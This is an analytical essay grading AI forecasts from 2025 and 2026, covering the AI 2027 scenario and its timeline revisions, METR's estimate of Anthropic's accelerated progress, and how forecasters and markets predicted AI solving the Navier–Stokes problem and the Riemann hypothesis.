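Todd is generous to company leaders. He writes that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well, but a prediction is hard to get wrong if it can take three times as long as stated. By that standard, Amodei's March 2025 claim that AI would write 90% of code within six months had until September 2026 to come true. Todd also worked out the six-to-18-month range after seeing the results, so only future predictions can test it.

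Todd found that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But he was wrong about mathematics, as was nearly everyone else. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a prize problem by the end of 2027.

### Forecasts that come due at the end of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. They asked about benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so nobody can score the whole survey yet.

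Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and several already look too low. She thought AI would probably score about 80% on FrontierMath, but it had passed that score by September. Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. By contrast, she had overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025.

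Her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, up from about five hours when she made it. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for a new Anthropic model was already about 12 hours. She concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

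The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that take people that long. For some of the longest ones, it also has to guess how much time a person would need. If METR's figure for December is equally uncertain, it may not show whether 24 hours was a good forecast.

Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but AI's mathematical results in the autumn have already proved her wrong about that. The others include organising a wedding for 100 guests and making a short film that could pass for a festival entry. She gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all of the leading company's AI research by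 the end of the year.

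## The AI 2027 scenario

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which describes almost month by month how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Cotra and the AI Digest respondents, by contrast, each made separate forecasts for a single date. *AI 2027* became the best-known detailed forecast from the enthusiast community, and it contains enough numbers for people to check its accuracy.

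Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### What the scenario predicted

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads AI development. In 2025, AI agents can order a meal or add up a month's expenses but often bungle the task, while specialised agents start to change programming. OpenBrain automates much of its coding in early 2026. In mid-2026 China's government merges the country's AI projects, and by late 2026 most people regard AI as the next major technology.

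In March 2027 OpenBrain develops "superhuman coders". It could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of them as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. They speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

The authors thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

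AI 2027 kept the year 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. A story made up of the likeliest next steps also tends to move too fast, because a step can take much longer than expected but only a little less. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. Choosing the likelier duration every time gives 15 months, but the chance that all five steps are that quick is 8% (0.6⁵), and the average total is 27 months.

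### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Many people took AI 2027 seriously because of an essay Kokotajlo had posted on LessWrong in August 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". In it he described each year from 2022 to 2026 and, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, predicted that chatbots and AI assistants would become popular. He also predicted that AI propaganda would become powerful, but the newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an AI 2027 author as conceding that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

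The AI Futures Project says the essay "held up well", and Alexander has also praised it. Kokotajlo runs the project and Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so neither assessment is independent. Readers also remember the essay partly because it did well. Kokotajlo considers AI 2027 more speculative than the essay, because the essay mostly extended existing trends, while the scenario goes on to describe an intelligence explosion.

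### The pace of progress

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It expressed the results as a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

Company valuations give a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. In the scenario, a valuation of $500 billion comes two months later, in June. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so the pace was roughly

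2 / 6 = 0.33

If the overall pace of progress is p times the scenario's, an event that the scenario places t months after April 2025 should come after t/p months. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, after 21 months, and reaches superintelligence after about 33. At a pace of 0.65, these become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

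*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gave 0.65 as its overall estimate for 2025. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 0.58 to 0.66, depending on the method, while the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. A footnote explains that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. That is a sensible reason to prefer the lower figure, but the result depends heavily on the weighting.

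| Measure | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Slow |
| Top company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | Slow |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Clear gains during 2025 | About the level assumed for early 2025 | Very slow |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, but perhaps no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |
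| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly fast |

Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path from the authors' April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, which two of the scenario's authors helped run, also forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 forecast revenue much more accurately than they did, though it drew on a few more months of information and covered one company instead of three.

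Second Thoughts notes that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's effect on research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and argues that the overall 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres. The AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high because the scenario came out before METR's trial of programmers. AI's contribution had grown during 2025, but only to about the level the authors had assumed at the start. The low score is therefore partly due to an overestimate of what AI was already contributing when the scenario was published, rather than to a wrong forecast of later progress.

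### Late by a month or by a third

The same result can be described as a near hit or a large miss. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified in late September, whereas the scenario had forecast 85% by August. The post concluded that progress was weeks behind the scenario.

A commenter calculated that the score had risen 12 points in six months, when the scenario implied 15 in five. That is 2 points a month instead of 3, or a third slower. The commenter also doubted that the 82% should count, because the model had made several attempts at each problem and another program had picked the best. Both descriptions of the delay are accurate, but the slower rate matters more for dates in 2027, because a constant slowdown delays later predictions more.

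In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. The update left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slow ones, so some of the increase may come from the change in the list.

They also acknowledged clear misses. The largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. China had not merged its AI projects. Traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had given only a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the scenario's level of protection against hackers and insiders.

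### An outside tracker

The authors graded their own predictions and chose the measures, weights and verdicts, but they published a spreadsheet that others can check. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside assessment, followed 53 predictions and reported these results in April 2026.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
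| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In total, 27 of the 53 predictions are confirmed, ahead or on track, or 27 of the 31 with a clear verdict. The second figure makes the scenario look more accurate than it has been shown to be, because it includes predictions judged "on track" that have not come true yet. Some predictions were also easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one of theirs, about companies training models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

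The tracker's creator has no connection to the scenario's authors but was deeply impressed by their work, and uses their grading as one reference point. In the tracker, most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, while several about risks came true early. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws. The tracker matches this to a model in the scenario from early 2027.

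### FutureSearch's slower forecast

AI 2027 came with a separate forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. The company FutureSearch co-wrote that forecast but disagreed with it. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median as 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, another co-author.

Both sides roughly agreed on when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, but disagreed about how long it would then take to get a superhuman coder working inside a real company.

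| Remaining step | FutureSearch | Lifland and Jurkovic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Handle very large, complex programs | 11 months | 3 months |
| Work without tests or other feedback | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Become cheap and fast enough | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Close other gaps, such as teamwork between agents | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Total | 57.5 months | 18.3 months |

Adding up the steps gives only a rough total, but FutureSearch's is about three times as long. FutureSearch (2025) used the same ratio for its overall forecast of superhuman coders.

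The largest disagreement was about feedback on long projects. An AI can practise on short tasks that a program checks, but Schwarz argues that if a project takes a person six months, it is hard to see how developers could produce training examples or check the results much faster than that. FutureSearch also expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the others assumed a fiftyfold fall. It allowed about another year for government intervention, company failures and competing priorities.

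### How the dates moved

The authors have revised their forecasts several times. These are their medians for AI taking over coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Kokotajlo's first date is for the intelligence explosion, and FutureSearch's 2032 leaves out the extra year for outside events. The AI Futures forecasts made from 2026 onward are for an "automated coder", a slightly less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

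Kokotajlo attributed the later dates in 2025 to better models of AI progress and slightly slower progress than he had expected. The authors were moving towards FutureSearch's view until Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in April 2026, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) put it. At about the same time, FutureSearch made its own date a year earlier.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New results led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one. Reaching the lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months less at the new rate. Unlike the first change, which follows from measurements, this one is a judgement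 that a single impressive model could easily have distorted.

In August the authors added two methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the second, the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times, and that each doubling took five months:

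log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The authors' full model also accounts for AI's effect on the pace of research. Kokotajlo was more confident because all three methods gave similar dates, but he had chosen the inputs for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### METR's report on Anthropic

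On 5 November 2026 METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, but it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's progress was nearer 1.3 or 3.

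When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

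Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. A company would rather rely entirely on such AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

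They reasoned that if progress had doubled and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In the scenario, AI speeds up progress by this much five months later, around spring 2027. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

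The "five months ahead" figure applies only to this one measure. That measure is closely related to the one that looked furthest behind in February and was still far behind the others in August. Either AI's contribution to research grew extraordinarily fast in 2026, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

### Why a doubling surprised forecasters

Doubling the pace of overall AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI improves through both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at the old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in pace.

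Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, research output is proportional to

√(labour × compute)

Doubling or tripling output without more compute requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the factor is really about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12, but people have previously overestimated how much AI speeds them up, including in METR's own trial.

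Others read the data more cautiously. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

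### Sound updating or overreaction

Kokotajlo's revisions up to August 2026 were not obviously too large. He moved about a year and a half later, a year and a half earlier, and then another seven months earlier. The squares of these moves add up to about 4.9, measured in years. His 80% range in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 years if the distribution is bell-shaped. By the check for overreaction described earlier, the revisions would be reasonable if his standard deviation in April 2025 was at least

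√(4.9 + 1.3²) ≈ 2.6 years

Jurkovic's 80% range at that time was 2026 to 2040, which implies about twice that. If Kokotajlo was even half as uncertain as Jurkovic, his revisions pass the test. The reversal is more suspicious, since a forecaster who overreacts to news will often have to reverse a revision. But one reversal could easily be chance, and the authors gave specific reasons for both changes.

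The November update is harder to defend. Lifland went from expecting an automated coder in January 2030 to expecting a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, at least two years before that date. To move from a 4% chance to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. METR's public evidence looks weaker than that. With the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies, the same calculation gives an AI-driven acceleration of only about 1.3 (1.4^0.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

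However, the 4% came from a model that may have been overconfident. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update in November must have made a mistake earlier, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before the report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If he is right, the authors had underreacted before November, and a large correction was appropriate.

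Another reason for a large update is that one forecaster had committed to it in advance. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that its author would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe in a speed-up of that size, which he then thought very unlikely. Cotra's estimate is well above that threshold, although it depends on her assumptions about labour and compute.

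The forecasters' methods still gave different dates after the report. Filtering their model for cases that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while extending the trend in how much employees say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the November forecast will look like an overreaction, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed AI down by then. In that case it could not be scored, because it was conditional on no such slowdown.

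## The Riemann hypothesis and other prize problems

A mathematician working with an AI model announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, ten days after *AI 2027* moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. It was the second Millennium Prize Problem solved with AI in less than three months. Most forecasters had not expected either result so soon.

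### What happened in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, and turned down the money. The other six were still open at the start of 2026: the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

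On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

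On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706 results, while Häggström counts 722 manuscripts. One of them proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let Li(x) be the standard estimate of that number, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. The hypothesis is then equivalent to

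|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

for some constant C. The October result allows an error of about x^(7/8) instead of x^(1/2). For primes up to 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is an error of around 10¹⁴ instead of 10⁸. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that this weaker result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

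The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed the proof.

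### The forecasts and their wording

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Play-money traders had bet on a similar event in Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Metaculus had several questions, including *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* and *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires a peer-reviewed paper.

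Another Metaculus question was when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis. The July 2026 value in the table comes from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the November value comes from Häggström. Williams reports the mathematician Terence Tao's date and a later LEAP forecast.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
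| January 2025 or earlier | Metaculus, 182 forecasters | "another Millennium Prize Problem" solved before 2028, by anyone | 58% |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI will "solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030" | 31% |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | "the next Millennium Prize Problem" solved by AI | 38% |
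| June 2026 | Metaculus, 17 forecasters | AI "operating independently" solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis settled, by anyone | 2040s |
| 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Any additional prize problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% |
| About October 2026 | Terence Tao | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 |
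| Days before 20 November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis settled, by anyone | 2035 |

For the Riemann hypothesis, the July median was at least 13 years too late, the November median about eight, and Tao's date 23. Forecasts of when the first of the six problems would be solved were closer. In November 2025, the median of 61 forecasters on Metaculus was September 2031, five years after OpenAI's announcement.

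The oldest forecast in the table, a 58% chance before 2028, looks best in hindsight. But it conflicts with the forecast of the 61 forecasters, who gave only a 25% chance to a solution by October 2028. The two questions had different forecasters and dates, but a gap that large suggests that at least one group had not thought carefully about its forecast.

On LEAP's question, the median expert gave 20.4% for 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's answers were similar, so the question doesn't help to decide which kind of forecaster was better.

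### Why the percentages measure different things

Metaculus's 38% sounds more optimistic than Manifold's 31%, but it has no deadline attached. It is the chance that AI, instead of a person, solves the next problem, whenever that happens. Reading between the quartiles of the 61-forecaster question gives about a 36% chance that anyone would solve one before 2030. If timing had nothing to do with who solved it, the chance of an AI solution by then would be

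0.36 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

An early solution was more likely to come from AI, so these forecasters probably had a figure above 14% in mind, but it could not exceed 36%.

The questions also differ in how much help people may give. LEAP counts AI as having substantially assisted if five expert mathematicians would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Riemann proof should easily meet that standard. Manifold's market is much stricter. The AI must produce the whole argument, and "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". The Riemann proof seems to fail that test, because Alpöge wrote that he "guided us to the right situation" before Claude outpaced him.

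The Navier–Stokes result is a better candidate, though its origin is disputed. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the question of whether OpenAI's models could have used the pair's data. Manifold's rules allow training on public material, so it would matter whether any ideas came from unpublished work.

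Some of the disagreement between forecasts is noise from small markets. In July 2025, Manifold had two markets titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, identical except that one capitalized "Artificial Intelligence". The probability of a solution between 2025 and 2029 was 31% in the lowercase market and 55% in the capitalized one. Traders could have made an expected profit by betting on those years in the first market and against them in the second, but each market had only about 50 traders, all using play money, and nobody had closed the gap.

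### Which questions have an answer

In clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, forecasters gave a 1% chance that AI would solve a prize problem before July 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* also stood at 1% in April 2025. Its description listed "the Diophantine Equation" among the unsolved problems and left out P versus NP, so its author evidently hadn't checked the list. In October, Navier–Stokes stood at 4% and Riemann at 2% in Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025*.

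AI solved none of the problems by those dates, so all these forecasts have excellent Brier scores. But someone who expected a solution in 2026 and someone who expected one in 2060 could both have given 1%.

LEAP's question could produce a more misleading score. It counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute therefore cannot recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028 or the Riemann proof before November 2028. The 2027 part of LEAP's question will almost certainly resolve "no", which would give the experts' 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.01 even though AI had solved two prize problems more than a year before the deadline.

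For the 2030 part to resolve "yes", a qualifying outlet has to publish one of the solutions by the end of 2028, and the institute then has to act quickly. The institute took seven years to recognise Perelman's proof. A similar delay would last until 2033, and the 2030 forecasts would then also count as too high. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize, but this need not prevent recognition, since the institute accepted Perelman's solution even though he refused the money.

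Manifold's market on a solution before 2030 accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or recognition by the institute, so it avoids the compulsory wait. It could still resolve "no" if reviewers are slow or if the judge decides that people supplied too many of the ideas. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* allows two more years and only requires AI to be the principal solver. These terms should make "yes" considerably more likely, but the market, which had 11 traders, stood at 35% in July 2025, just four points higher than the first.

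A competing human attempt might complicate the Riemann case. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of about 940 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. Referees may still find it easier to review than 17 million lines of code.

### The Metaculus date for Riemann

Mowshowitz points out that the 2035 median was partly stale, because many forecasters do not update their forecasts. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but enough old ones can still outweigh them. Suppose 80 people once gave 2050, 20 have just given 2028, and each recent forecast has three times the weight of an old one. The new forecasts have 60 units of weight and the old ones 80, so the median remains 2050.

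Metaculus's median forecast for the stricter question about an independent AI moved little. It was August 2035 in August 2025, with 18 forecasters, and December 2035 in June 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI's model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous open problem. With so few forecasters, the median is weak evidence of what informed observers thought.

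Stale forecasts cannot explain the whole error. Mowshowitz assumes that up-to-date forecasters expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026. A forecaster who assumed a constant annual chance of a proof, with a median wait of eight years, would have put the probability at about 8% for the following year and only 1% for the remaining six weeks of 2026.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic said a staff member who was not a mathematician had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Scientific American reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from the approaches involved to the full problem.

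Maynard may well have been right about those approaches. Alpöge says his proof descends from a different argument, by Stepanov, and his timeline of the work begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis came 41 days later. Forecasters could not have known about this route in August, but they could have allowed for the chance that a new one would appear.

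The evidence was public after 6 October. When someone asked Aaronson the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was "still several more years" away, he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and cited the weaker result from October. His answer can't be scored because he gave no probability, but he had drawn the right lesson from what was already known. A commenter on his blog went further, claiming to have predicted the proof "again and again" and to have bet a penny on it, but people who make such claims are easy to find after the event.

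Tao's 2050 date was speculation about when an AI-assisted proof might come, and he gave no probability for it. In March 2026 he had said that mathematicians prize the problem because they were fairly sure a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof does seem to contain new ideas, one of which Alpöge calls "new and shocking", though Williams cautions that the proof is too long and rough for mathematicians to have judged its wider value. Tao may therefore have been right about what a proof required and wrong only about how soon AI could supply it.

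Claude, an AI forecaster, did no better. It gave a 0.05% chance that an effort of this kind would succeed within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". That forecast has a log score of 7.6, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of 10% (lower is better). On reflection, Claude recognised that its largest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

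### What LEAP's forecasters argued

LEAP summarized the written reasons its participants gave for high and low forecasts in 2025. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Many low forecasters relied on history. People had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If that rate had continued, the chance that anyone would solve another between September 2025 and the end of 2030 would have been

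1 − e^(−5.3/25) ≈ 19%

This is almost exactly the median forecast. The superforecaster Dan Mayland thought this rate was too high, because the problems were about a century old on average. One solution in 700 problem-years, with six problems left, gives only 4%. But the Clay Institute chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the earlier years could not contain a success, and including them biases the rate downwards. Using either rate also means assuming that the people and tools working on the problems stay roughly the same, which turned out to be wrong.

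The claim that AI needed an entirely new architecture also proved wrong. Some forecasters who gave low probabilities thought language models could only match patterns and apply known techniques, and one expert wrote that any novel results would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". This may have been a fair description of AI in the summer of 2025, but it was a poor guide to the following year. Another expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems, 15 months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution.

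Forecasters who gave low probabilities also argued that Olympiad problems, on which AI had just reached gold-medal level, can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a prize problem can take a whole career. They noted that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. They were right on both points, but AI progress closed the gap between those tests and the prize problems in about a year.

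The best argument of the forecasters who gave low probabilities was the two-year wait. Anyone who applied it consistently would have given less than 10% for 2027. The experts' median suggests that many of them either overlooked the rule or were forecasting whether the mathematics would be done rather than whether the question's conditions would be met.

High forecasters most often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and off by about two months on the date, but a different company announced the solution. Low forecasters mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Doing so is usually sensible, given the record of company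 leaders on driverless cars, but in this case the statement was the most specific evidence available.

Mayland took the statement seriously. He thought the question had become largely how far to trust Hassabis, and he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the medians. He reminded himself that tasks people find extremely hard may be easier for machines, and he thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

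Other forecasters who gave high probabilities argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers, and that ordinary improvements in language models would be enough if people combined them with tools such as Lean. Alpöge and Claude worked in roughly this way. The forecasters who gave high probabilities mostly ignored how often such problems had been solved in the past, which would normally be a weakness. One year of fast progress is not enough to show that they reasoned better in general, but they did identify the features of mathematics that mattered for this question.

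Another explanation for the error is that the problems were easier than everyone thought. According to Häggström, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepted this possibility but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams is less sure how much to conclude, because the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

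### P versus NP on Kalshi

After the proof, attention moved to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In November 2025, the median date among the 21 forecasters on a Metaculus question was September 2072. On Kalshi, the price of a contract on someone resolving the problem before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50% within roughly a week of the Riemann announcement.

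Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he also thought the old price had been too low and had no strong opinion about the new one. A move from 5% to 50% requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if P versus NP is about to be solved as if it is not. The Riemann proof could be that strong only if it had a chance of about 5% or less when P versus NP was not about to be solved. Most forecasters had given the proof low odds, so a trader who trusted both those odds and the old price could defend the jump. If the old price should have been 15%, evidence about six times as likely would have been enough.

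The price for the contract's earlier deadline is harder to defend. On 25 November traders gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution within 37 days, which Mowshowitz considered possible but too high. If the daily chance had stayed the same after New Year, that would have implied about an 85% chance before 2028. The actual prices for the two deadlines implied that a resolution was about three times as likely per day before New Year as during 2027. That could make sense if traders suspected that a company already had a proof, the possibility Claude had overlooked. Even then, other people would have had to verify it by the end of December. Mowshowitz thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

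## Betting markets and financial markets

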